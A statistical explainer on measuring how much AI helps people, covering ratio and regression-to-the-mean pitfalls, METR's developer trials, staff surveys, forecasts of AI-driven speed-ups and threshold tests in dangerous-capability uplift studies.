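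Dividing two different quantities by the same baseline can also create a misleading correlation between them. Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that if three unrelated measurements are equally variable relative to their means, dividing two of them by the third creates a correlation of about 0.5. Franz, drawing on later work by Kronmal and others, gives a hypothetical example in which counties with more women have more babies and more storks. A researcher who tries to adjust for the number of women by comparing babies per woman with storks per woman still finds a strong correlation, because the number of babies is not strictly proportional to the number of women.

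An uplift study could make the same mistake when testing whether heavier AI use goes with greater uplift. Suppose that, for each task, a researcher divides both the AI arm's score and the number of messages sent to the AI by the control score. Tasks with low control scores will tend to have high values of both ratios, even if sending more messages achieves nothing. Franz instead recommends a regression with the denominator as a separate predictor. This works properly only if the denominator contains little error, so a control score from 15 attempts would leave some of the false correlation in place.

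### Does AI help weaker performers most?

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger lists several well-known studies in which less skilled workers gained most from AI, and questions whether this will reduce economic inequality. Whether noise could have produced the findings themselves depends on how each study measured skill and what it compared.

The strongest design is that of Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Their working paper covers 444 college-educated professionals who did writing tasks suited to their occupations. Everyone completed a first task without AI, and a random half then received ChatGPT for the second. The grade on the first task measured baseline skill. On average, ChatGPT raised quality by 0.4 standard deviations and cut the time taken by 0.8. (In the later version, with 453 people, Noy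 and Zhang give these as an 18% rise and a 40% fall.)

In the control arm, first and second grades had a correlation of 0.49. By the formula above, gains in that arm would have a correlation of about −0.5 with first grades, although nobody in it had ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang avoided this problem by comparing the arms. With ChatGPT, the correlation between first and second grades fell to 0.25, so a weak first grade was much less predictive of a weak second grade than it was without AI. If these correlations are treated as slopes, someone one standard deviation below average gained about 0.64 standard deviations in quality from ChatGPT, and someone one standard deviation above average gained about 0.16. Regression to the mean cannot explain this difference, because it affects both arms and people were assigned to them at random.

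Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant at different times. They measured skill from each agent's speed, success in resolving problems and customer ratings before the assistant arrived. Their 2023 working paper reports that agents resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. The novice and low-skilled agents also gained more in absolute terms, because a percentage gain near zero is also near zero in issues per hour.

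Records from months of work are less noisy than a single test, which reduces regression to the mean. But the company did not assign the assistant at random. The comparison group is agents who did not yet have it, and researchers can tell how much a low-ranked agent would have improved without it only by comparing agents of similar rank.

The evidence by skill group is harder to interpret in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study of 758 management consultants. The researchers split the consultants at the median score on an initial assessment task. According to Empirical Economics of AI, a site that summarises research, the 2023 working paper reported that quality rose by 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half. A more recent Harvard Business School account gives 31% and 11%. The working paper describes its percentages as gains relative to the consultants' own scores, which suggests that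 the gains were measured against their assessment scores.

That kind of comparison can produce such numbers even when uplift is the same for everyone. Suppose assessment scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with later scores is 0.5, and AI adds 1.2 points to everyone's score.

| Half on the assessment | Assessment | Later score without AI | Later score with AI | Gain over own assessment | Gain over controls in the same half |
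|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 50% | 33% (1.2 points) |
| Upper | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 17% | 27% (1.2 points) |

These invented figures show that the gap between 43% and 17% is weak evidence by itself, not that the published result is an artefact. If the 31% and 11% instead compare AI users with controls from the same half, they would mean that the difference in scores between the halves really narrowed. For the gains to be equal in points, the upper half's score without AI would have to be 2.8 times the lower half's. With the control scores in the table, 31% and 11% would be gains of 1.1 and 0.5 points.

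*Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, by co-author Ethan Mollick, brought the 43% figure to a wide audience and calls AI a "skill leveler". The finding applies only to tasks that the AI could do well. On the task beyond its ability, AI lowered the chance of a right answer by 19 percentage points. That reversal is much better evidence that uplift differs between tasks than a moderate gap between two ratios would be.

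Later evidence is mixed. In a randomised experiment reported in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces and colleagues (2026) gave a business problem to 1,174 adults with varied education. Lichtinger counts it among the studies that found levelling. They used education as the measure of skill. A person's education does not depend on luck in an earlier test, so ranking people by it creates no false link with their gains.

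If *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?*, the study of children's stories, used the stories written without AI both to rank the children and as their baseline, noise alone would make the weakest third appear to gain and the strongest third appear to lose. OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) instead stresses the user's expertise and ability to evaluate the AI's output. Its review of experiments concludes that gains depend on both, which would favour stronger users on some tasks.

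Hong and colleagues tested directly whether prior experience changed the effect of AI, but only for the first core task, because too few people succeeded at the others. For each additional standard deviation of biology experience, the odds ratio for AI was multiplied by 0.68, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.36. The estimate suggests that less experienced people benefited more, but the data are also compatible with the opposite. The trial recruited novices, so participants' experience varied little.

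The same trial provides a good example of a common error. Scores on a reasoning test significantly predicted success in the control arm (*P* = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (*P* = 0.075). It is tempting to conclude that AI made reasoning ability less important. Yet the odds ratios were 1.95 and 1.84, which are nearly the same, and the direct test of the difference gave *P* = 0.90. (Participants also took the reasoning test at the end of the study, and only 127 of the 153 took it, so it lacks the protection of a measurement made before random assignment.)

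The evidence that AI helps weaker performers most is good for short writing tasks and reasonable for customer service. It does not follow that a complete novice will gain more than an expert on a long technical task, where the AI's mistakes may be harder for the novice to notice.

### What the spread of scores can reveal

Researchers can look for varied effects without any baseline test by comparing the spread of scores in the two arms. If AI added the same number of points to everyone, the AI arm's scores would all move up together and keep the same standard deviation. In general,

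AI-arm variance = control-arm variance + variance of individual uplift + 2 × covariance between uplift and score without AI.

A smaller variance in the AI arm is more informative than a larger one. The variance of people's gains cannot be negative, so the covariance between gains and scores without AI must be negative, meaning that people who would have scored lower without AI tended to gain more. This supports Noy and Zhang's finding that inequality in performance fell. The inference can fail if AI only makes people's work more consistent from day to day, or if many scores reach the maximum. A larger variance is ambiguous because stronger people may have gained more, or gains may have varied for reasons unrelated to skill.

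Equal variances do not show that everyone gained equally, because no one knows how each person would have scored in the other arm. The standard deviation of individual uplift can be anything from the difference between the two arms' standard deviations to their sum. If both arms have a standard deviation of 20 points, the range is 0 to 40. If AI reduced the standard deviation from 20 to 10, the range would be 10 to 30, so uplift would have to vary between people, sampling error aside.

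However, with ten people per arm and normally distributed scores, chance alone can easily make one arm's standard deviation up to twice the other's. A trial would need about 160 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in standard deviation from 20 points to 16.

Researchers can learn even less from success-or-failure outcomes, because the success rate fixes the variance. When AI raises success from 20% to 40%, it may have helped 20% of people and harmed nobody. Or it may have helped 40% who would otherwise have failed, and caused the 20% who would otherwise have succeeded to fail. Both cases give the same expected success rates in a randomised trial.

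### A reanalysis of METR's developer data

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a March 2026 blog post by TFD, looks for variation in how AI affected software developers' speed in an experiment by the research organisation METR. TFD began with an overall speed-up of 6%. Developers had estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for it. TFD asked whether AI saved more time on the tasks where developers expected it to save more.

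The raw difference between the two estimates gave odd results, possibly because of outliers. TFD then split the tasks by whether developers expected AI to save at least 60 minutes. The estimated speed-up was 12% for tasks that met this cut-off and 5% for the rest. To compare developers, TFD fitted a mixed model, which partially pools their individual effects. The estimated speed-up from this model was 7% on average and 25% for the developer whom AI helped most.

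Developers made their estimates before random assignment, so luck in the actual completion times could not have influenced them. The cut-off is a weaker part of the analysis. TFD aimed for estimates that leaned towards large speed-ups and found by experimenting that a high threshold gave a larger contrast. The cut-off also mixes expected benefit with task length. A ten-hour task qualifies if the developer expects AI to save 10% of the time, but a one-hour task does not qualify even if the expected saving is 50%. The ratio of the two estimates would separate benefit from length better and match the model, which uses the logarithm of time.

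TFD reports no intervals and states that its aim was estimation, not describing uncertainty. METR's interval for newly recruited developers ran from a 15% speed-up to a 9% slowdown, more than three times as wide as the gap between 5% and 12%. Comparisons between two parts of a sample are usually even less precise. The 25% figure is the highest of many estimates. Partial pooling has already drawn it towards the average, but how far depends on the estimated variance between developers, and TFD does not report the uncertainty in that variance.

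Developers also withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the most helped tasks may be missing from the data. TFD roughly allowed for this by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most helped ones in the sample. This raised the overall speed-up to 20%, though TFD states that the figure is not a best guess. All of these numbers describe one dataset. A new experiment could test the patterns they suggest, ideally by naming the log ratio of developers' estimates in advance as the measure of expected benefit.

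## Speed-ups and time savings

Time results are also ratios, but researchers report them either as a change in time or as a speed-up. If a task takes two hours without AI and one hour with it, AI has cut the time by 50% and doubled the speed. If *t* is the time with AI divided by the time without it, the change in time is *t* − 1 and the speed-up is 1 ÷ *t*.

| Time with AI ÷ time without | Change in time | Speed-up |
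|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −90% | 10 |
| 0.25 | −75% | 4 |
| 0.50 | −50% | 2 |
| 0.80 | −20% | 1.25 |
| 1.19 | +19% | 0.84 |

A time saving cannot exceed 100%, but a speed-up has no upper limit. Going from 4 times the original speed to 10 times more than doubles the speed-up but saves only another 15% of the original time.

The word "speedup" can refer to either a percentage reduction in time or a percentage increase in speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) uses it for the reduction in time, and acknowledges that this is "a mild abuse of language" because the word properly refers to a rate. In this usage, a 20% speedup means 1.25 times the speed.

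### Why analysts use log time

Completion times are usually skewed. Most programming tasks might take an hour or two and a few might take ten, so one long task can dominate an arm's average. AI is also more likely to change times by a percentage than by a fixed number of minutes. Taking the logarithm of each time helps with both problems, because it reduces the influence of long tasks and turns equal percentage changes into equal differences.

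Exponentiating the difference in average log time between the arms gives a ratio of geometric means. This equals the ratio of ordinary averages if AI changes all task times by the same percentage, but not if it makes times more variable. Suppose developers using AI finish some tasks almost at once but lose time on failed approaches in others. If log times are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.7 without AI and 0.9 with it, and the geometric means are equal, then the average time is 17% longer with AI.

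### Typical tasks and total time

The geometric mean of several speed-ups can also mislead about total time. Suppose AI makes nine one-hour tasks four times faster and does not change a 20-hour task.

| Summary | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Mean of the ten speed-ups | 3.7 |
| Geometric mean of the ten speed-ups | 3.5 |
| Total time without AI ÷ total time with AI | 1.3 |

Total time falls from 29 hours to 22.25, a saving of 23%. The long task took 69% of the original time, but the geometric mean gives it only 10% of the weight. Even if AI did the nine short tasks instantly, the total would still be 20 hours, a speed-up of only 1.45. The geometric mean can also understate the speed-up in total time. If AI made only the 20-hour task four times faster, the geometric mean would be 1.15, but the speed-up in total time would be 2.1.

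The geometric mean describes a typical task, so it suits a developer who wants to know what to expect from the next one. A manager who wants to know how much sooner a team will finish a list of tasks needs the ratio of total times.

The overall speed-up also depends on whether it is calculated for the work people did before they had AI or the work they do now. In an analysis of coding transcripts, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the speed-up is 20/8 = 2.5. But if the researcher spent four hours coding and four hours in meetings before having AI, the same work now takes 1 + 4 = 5 hours, so the speed-up is 8/5 = 1.6. In both cases coding fills half the day and AI makes it four times faster, but the 2.5 includes extra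 coding that the researcher would not have had time for without AI.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR's first trial, which Becker and colleagues ran, fixed the list of tasks in advance. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

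The analysis used a regression on log time:

ln(time) = *α* + *β* × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + *δ* × ln(forecast time without AI) + error.

This is covariate adjustment on the log scale, with the developer's forecast as the predictor, and *e* to the power *β* is the ratio of times. Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. On the log scale, the estimate is 0.17, with a symmetric interval from 0.02 to 0.33.

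The adjustment made a large difference. Average times were 34% longer with AI, but the AI tasks happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Correcting for that gap alone would reduce the 34% to about 22%.

The slowdown held up when the researchers changed the method. Screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' self-reported times on the same tasks. Extreme assumptions about missing review times gave 14% and 23%. The standard interval is calculated as if the tasks were independent, although only 16 developers did them. Resampling the developers as well as their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval, which matters when the lower limit is only 2%. The result applies to experts working on mature projects they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn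 against extending it to new projects or unfamiliar code.

### The late-2025 trial and its control condition

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It paid them $50 an hour to work on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR calls the results speedups of −18% and −4%. These are changes in the time taken, so the minus signs mean that developers were faster with AI, though readers could mistake a negative speedup for a slowdown.

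| Trial and group | Change in time (95% interval) | Speed-up (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

The ends of each interval swap places in the conversion, because the longest time is the lowest speed. Both late-2025 intervals include no effect.

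METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers avoided working without AI, as the control condition required. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran AI agents also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

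Some developers refuse to join the study or withhold tasks before tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks, but they are no longer typical of developers' work. Developers who leave no-AI tasks unfinished do so after assignment, so the completed AI and no-AI tasks may differ in difficulty. Unclear time records make the measured times unreliable, mainly for AI tasks.

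METR believes the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The first trial offers some support for this: its developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. If AI sped up the tasks in the trial by a factor of 1.04 and the withheld tasks by a factor of 3, and the withheld tasks made up 40% of the workload, the overall speed-up would be about 1.4.

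The true speed-up could still be smaller than the estimates. Some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, and if they accepted worse code from AI, part of the measured saving came from lower standards. METR's argument also covers only bias, not sampling error, and both intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase."

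METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would deter even more of those who rely on AI and make the result less precise.

### When the time without AI is a guess

Some methods replace the control arm with someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. An estimate of twice the true time doubles the calculated speed-up. Asking more people does not remove this bias if they all tend to err in the same direction.

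METR's first trial measured how large this error can be. Before starting, developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had reduced their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Economists forecast a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts forecast 38%. The developers' forecast compares average times, while their later estimate averages one ratio per developer and the measured effect comes from log times. But calculating the measured effect from average times too would make the error larger, since it gives the raw 34% increase.

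If this gap of about 40 percentage points is used to correct other surveys, the result depends on the scale. Suppose people report a threefold speed-up, which is a time saving of 67%. Subtracting 39 points from the saving leaves 28%, a speed-up of 1.4. The correction can also be applied to speed. The developers believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when the true figure was 0.84, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 3 by that factor gives a speed-up of 2. One trial with 16 developers cannot show which correction is better, or whether either applies to other people and newer tools.

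METR analyzed transcripts of 5,305 coding sessions that seven of its staff members had with Claude Code in January 2026. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each day's successful work. METR divided this estimate by the time staff had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

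METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates they were checked against, and usually too high. METR measured uncertainty by resampling each person's days, which captures day-to-day variation but not a tendency to overestimate every day. Staff also used AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample of one person's work, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI.

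To try to separate speed from value, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording. METR illustrates the difference with someone who spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build without AI. The overall speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even though the rest of the week's work went no faster and the website may be worth little.

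The value answers also have problems. The answers to two of the questions should have been roughly reciprocals, but they were not. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

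AI companies use similar surveys to judge how much AI speeds up their own research. The Decoder reports that 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate of 4 times their normal output with AI in March 2026, and that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, its framing and people's poor record of answering such questions accurately.

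Counting output avoids asking people to guess, but it raises the problem of weighting again. Anthropic's staff produced about eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates what this means for research output with a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*),

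where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. This is a weighted geometric mean. If *β* is one half and the other work does not change, eight times as much code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much research.

Kwa's best estimate is about 2.5, since AI probably speeds up unimportant code most. The estimate would be lower still if AI's code were wordier. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 lowers the estimate to around 2.

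METR's most recent work on the subject, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), replaces the guess with the company's own record, comparing how fast Anthropic's models are improving with how fast they improved before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the rate has roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Staff said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

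A historical baseline has weaknesses too. METR acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier years, which would make the ratio too high. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The ratio alone also does not measure what AI contributed. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this estimate well.

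### Tracking "uplift minus one"

Forecasters also use these estimates to predict when AI will take over most programming. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that the speed-up from AI minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because a speed-up of 1 means no benefit, so the remainder is the gain itself. But the subtraction shrinks the estimate and leaves its error unchanged. A speed-up of 1.2 ± 0.1 becomes a gain of 0.2 ± 0.1, and the relative error rises from 8% to 50%. In general,

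relative error of the gain = relative error of the speed-up × speed-up ÷ (speed-up − 1).

The multiplier is 6 at a speed-up of 1.2, 2 at a speed-up of 2, and 1.3 at a speed-up of 4, so the problem is worst when AI's effect is still small.

One of the group's forecasters estimates that AI now doubles programming speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that AI could replace human programmers at a speed-up of about 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. If the current speed-up were 1.2 ± 0.1 instead, it would take 30 to 38 months. If the speed-up itself doubled every five months, the same uncertainty would change the answer by only about one month.

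The doubling time is also uncertain. The group starts from two surveys of Anthropic staff about seven months apart, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4. The gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and so doubled about every two months, which the group lengthens to 3.5 months because the later model was ahead of the long-term trend. But the 1.25 is a median among people chosen for heavy use of Claude Code, while the group describes the 4 as a geometric mean from a different survey. In another Anthropic survey, which the forum user wunan cites, the median speed-up was 2 and the mean was over 3. Those figures imply gains of 1 and more than 2, so switching from the median to the mean would look like a full doubling.

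The group recognises that staff probably overestimate their speed-up, but argues that this matters little unless the bias has grown a lot. That is true if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, which cancels out of the doubling time, but not if they exaggerate their speed by a constant factor. If both answers were 20% too high, the true speed-ups would be 1.04 and 3.33, and the gain would have doubled every 1.2 months instead of every two. If staff overstated their speed as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the 1.25 would really be 0.84, so the initial gain would be negative and no doubling time could be calculated.

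Trial results have the same problem. METR's second trial gave central estimates of 1.04 and 1.2 for the speed-up in its two sets of developers, and both intervals go down to 0.92. Yet the group reads the trial as showing a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, and one forecaster treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Forecasters can reduce the problem by fitting the growth curve to the speed-ups, with their standard errors, instead of first subtracting 1 and taking logarithms. A noisy early estimate near 1 would then have much less influence on the doubling time.

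## Comparing models and testing against risk thresholds

Developers use uplift trials to test whether a new model helps people more than an older one does, and whether that help exceeds a level the developers consider dangerous. Uplift ratios can be misleading on both questions because each ratio depends on the scores of a few control participants.

### Several models and one control arm

A trial can save money by comparing several models with the same control arm. Suppose that in the running example another ten people use an older model and average 40 points, while those with the newer model average 60 as before. The table shows what the study would report if its controls happened to score one standard error too low or too high.

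| Control mean | Uplift ratio, older model | Uplift ratio, newer model | Newer ÷ older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7 | 2.14 | 3.21 | 1.5 |
| 25.0 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| 31.3 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 1.5 |

As with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a low control score raises both ratios by the same percentage. For two models that both average 60 points, the control arm contributes 0.064 of the 0.075 variance in each log ratio, so the errors in the two log ratios have a correlation of about 0.85. The errors in the two uplift differences have a correlation of 0.5.

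Sharing a control arm also makes it more likely that two models with no effect will both appear to help. If each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, both will do so about 0.06% of the time with separate control arms and about 0.46% of the time with a shared one.

Researchers can compare how much two models help without using the controls' scores. The ratio in the last column of the table is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 whatever the controls score, with a 95% interval of 1.03 to 2.18, calculated on the log scale. The intervals for the two uplift ratios, 0.89 to 2.87 and 1.40 to 4.11, overlap so much that the models would seem impossible to tell apart to a reader who looked only at those.

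A shared control arm should be larger than each AI arm, because every uplift estimate uses it. When uplift is measured as a difference, the best size for the control arm is the size of one AI arm multiplied by the square root of the number of models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview trial had only 6 controls among its 28 participants, so it was better suited to comparing its two models with each other than to measuring each model's difference from the control arm. About 12 controls and 8 people per model would have been better for that.

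### Why a ratio can rise from one trial to the next

When each model has its own trial and controls, the control errors no longer cancel. Suppose a developer tests the same model twice, with ten new people per arm each time. The second uplift ratio will be at least 25% higher than the first about 28% of the time, and at least twice as high about 4% of the time. If the two trials had tested different models, readers could easily mistake either increase for progress.

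Testing the older model again as an extra arm in the new trial solves this. In the example with averages of 40 and 60, the interval for the newer model's advantage would be 0.68 to 3.32 from separate trials with control means of 25, compared with 1.03 to 2.18 from the direct comparison. The extra arm also ensures that both models are tested with the same tasks, graders and kind of participant.

Repeating an uplift study for a new model takes considerable resources. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model, but an uplift study needs a new group of people. The older model may also have changed. Another interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, found that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee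 researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

### When the baseline moves

Even a large and careful control arm only measures what people can do without the AI, with the tools available at the time. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, including provisional advice on uplift studies. They warn that search engines increasingly include AI and that AI now writes some of what people find online, so controls given only internet access may still get help from AI. Some studies try to limit controls to the online resources of 2023, but those conditions are hard to recreate.

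Controls may also break the rules and use AI. If a share *q* of them do, and AI helps them as much as it helps the AI arm, the control mean rises from *C* to *C* + *q*(*A* − *C*).

| Share of controls using AI | Control mean | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 35 | 2.40 |
| 5% | 26.75 | 33.25 | 2.24 |
| 20% | 32 | 28 | 1.88 |
| 50% | 42.5 | 17.5 | 1.41 |

About 5% of the controls in Hong and colleagues' trial reported using AI tools, which would have had little effect on the measured uplift. A rate of 20% would be a serious problem for anyone comparing the uplift ratio with a risk threshold. Paying participants for good performance may encourage cheating, but studies of determined attackers need motivated participants.

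The practitioners suggested blocking sites on the network, lending out restricted laptops, keeping the study arms apart, and offering an amnesty after the study so that people could admit to using AI. Some also suggested removing the rule-breakers from the data. Removing them can create a new bias, because people who cheat may differ from people who don't. For example, ten controls might average 25 points without AI, with the two weakest scoring 5 each. If those two use AI and are removed, the control average rises to 30 and the uplift ratio falls from 2.4 to 2.0.

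*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in their assigned arm. A secondary analysis can then estimate the effect of actually using AI, most simply by dividing the uplift difference by the gap in AI use between the arms. If everyone in the AI arm and 20% of the controls used AI, an uplift difference of 28 points becomes 28 ÷ 0.8 = 35 points. The standard error grows by the same factor. This method assumes that assignment affects scores only through AI use. Correcting an uplift ratio is less simple because it also requires an estimate of how the same people would have scored without AI.

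Over several years, a moving baseline can hide a large change. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose that the tools available to controls improve along with the models:

| Trial | Controls with current tools | With the newest model | Ratio to current controls | Ratio to the first controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 60 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Second | 35 | 70 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
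| Third | 48 | 80 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Each new model seems to provide less uplift than the last when the baseline is current tools, even as people become steadily more capable. If the baseline stays fixed at the first control arm, uplift keeps rising, but the newest model gets credit for help that people could already get elsewhere. The current baseline is better suited to deciding whether to release one more model, and the fixed baseline to estimating how much more dangerous the world has become since people had no AI. A trial with three arms (no AI, already available AI, and the new model) can address both, as long as the researchers can still create a believable no-AI condition. METR's second developer trial showed how hard that becomes once people rely on AI.

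Users' skill changes too. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Another wanted studies to separate how well people use a model now from how well they will use it a few years after its release. Training participants helps, but training only the AI arm may teach its members something about the task itself. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training both arms can avoid this.

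A historical baseline combines all of these changes. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported 2.09 times the baseline number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), using an earlier period as the baseline. If the number would have grown by 20% without AI, the ratio attributable to AI would be 2.09 ÷ 1.2 = 1.74. If programmers had also begun to split their work into smaller requests, the ratio for useful output would be lower still. Companies often introduce a tool to one group of staff at a time, and one of the practitioners saw this as a missed opportunity. Data from staff still waiting for the tool can show how much output would have changed without it, provided that the order of introduction is unrelated to how productive people are.

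### Testing a multiplier without dividing

In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic considered risk acceptable at an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less and treated a ratio of 5 or more as a sign of significant additional risk. Stating a limit as a ratio makes sense if harm is proportional to the number of successful attempts, because tripling everyone's chance of success would then triple the expected harm.

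Researchers can test such a limit *k* by checking whether *A* − *kC*, the numerator of Fieller's statistic, is clearly above or below zero. When both means have the same standard error, the standard error of *A* − *kC* is √(1 + *k*²) times as large.

| Threshold | *A* − *kC* | Standard error | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 60 − 70 = −10 | 18.8 | −0.53 |
| 5 | 60 − 125 = −65 | 32.2 | −2.02 |

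The running example's ratio of 2.4 is below 2.8, but the data are almost as compatible with a ratio above 2.8 as with one below it. The result for 5 is just significant at the two-sided 5% level with the normal cut-off of 1.96, but just short of significance with the cut-off of 2.10 that suits two arms of ten.

The results for Claude Opus 4 are similar. With averages of 63 and 25, and nine people per group, the result for a threshold of 2.8 is −7. Its standard error is about 13 if the published "±13" is a standard deviation and about 17 if it is half of a 95% interval. Under either reading, the trial doesn't show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.8. The result for a threshold of 5 is −62, which is 2.8 standard errors below zero under the first reading and 2.2 under the second, so the trial is fairly good evidence against a fivefold uplift in plan scores.

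If scores cannot exceed 100%, the AI arm can average 2.8 times the control score only if the controls average below about 36%. In Anthropic's later trial with Claude Opus 4.5, the controls averaged about 34%, so the ratio would have been only 2.9 even if everyone in the AI arm had scored 100%. A developer that keeps a fixed multiplier while recruiting more skilled participants may end up with a threshold that no model could cross.

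The test also changes the best split of participants. If scores vary equally in both arms, a study testing whether the ratio exceeds *k* is most precise with *k* controls per AI user, because the test multiplies any error in the control mean by *k*. For a threshold of 2.8 and 20 participants, using 15 controls and 5 AI users instead of equal arms would reduce the variance of *A* − *kC* by about 18%.

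### Who bears the burden of proof

A threshold test can show that the ratio is below the threshold, that it is above, or neither. The next table gives the chance of each result for a threshold of 2.8, with ten people per arm, a true control mean of 25 and one-sided tests at the 5% level. The last column gives the number of people per arm needed for an 80% chance of reaching the correct conclusion.

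| True AI mean | True ratio | Shown to be below 2.8 | Shown to be above 2.8 | Undecided | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 77% | Under 0.1% | 23% | 11 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 28% | 0.3% | 72% | 55 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 13% | 1.5% | 85% | 220 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 0.3% | 28% | 72% | 55 |

In a small trial, the outcome therefore depends mostly on the default decision when the result is inconclusive. If the developer must show that uplift is below the limit, a model that gives no help will fail 23% of the time. If someone else must show that uplift is above the limit, a model that raises scores from 25 to 90 will pass 72% of the time.

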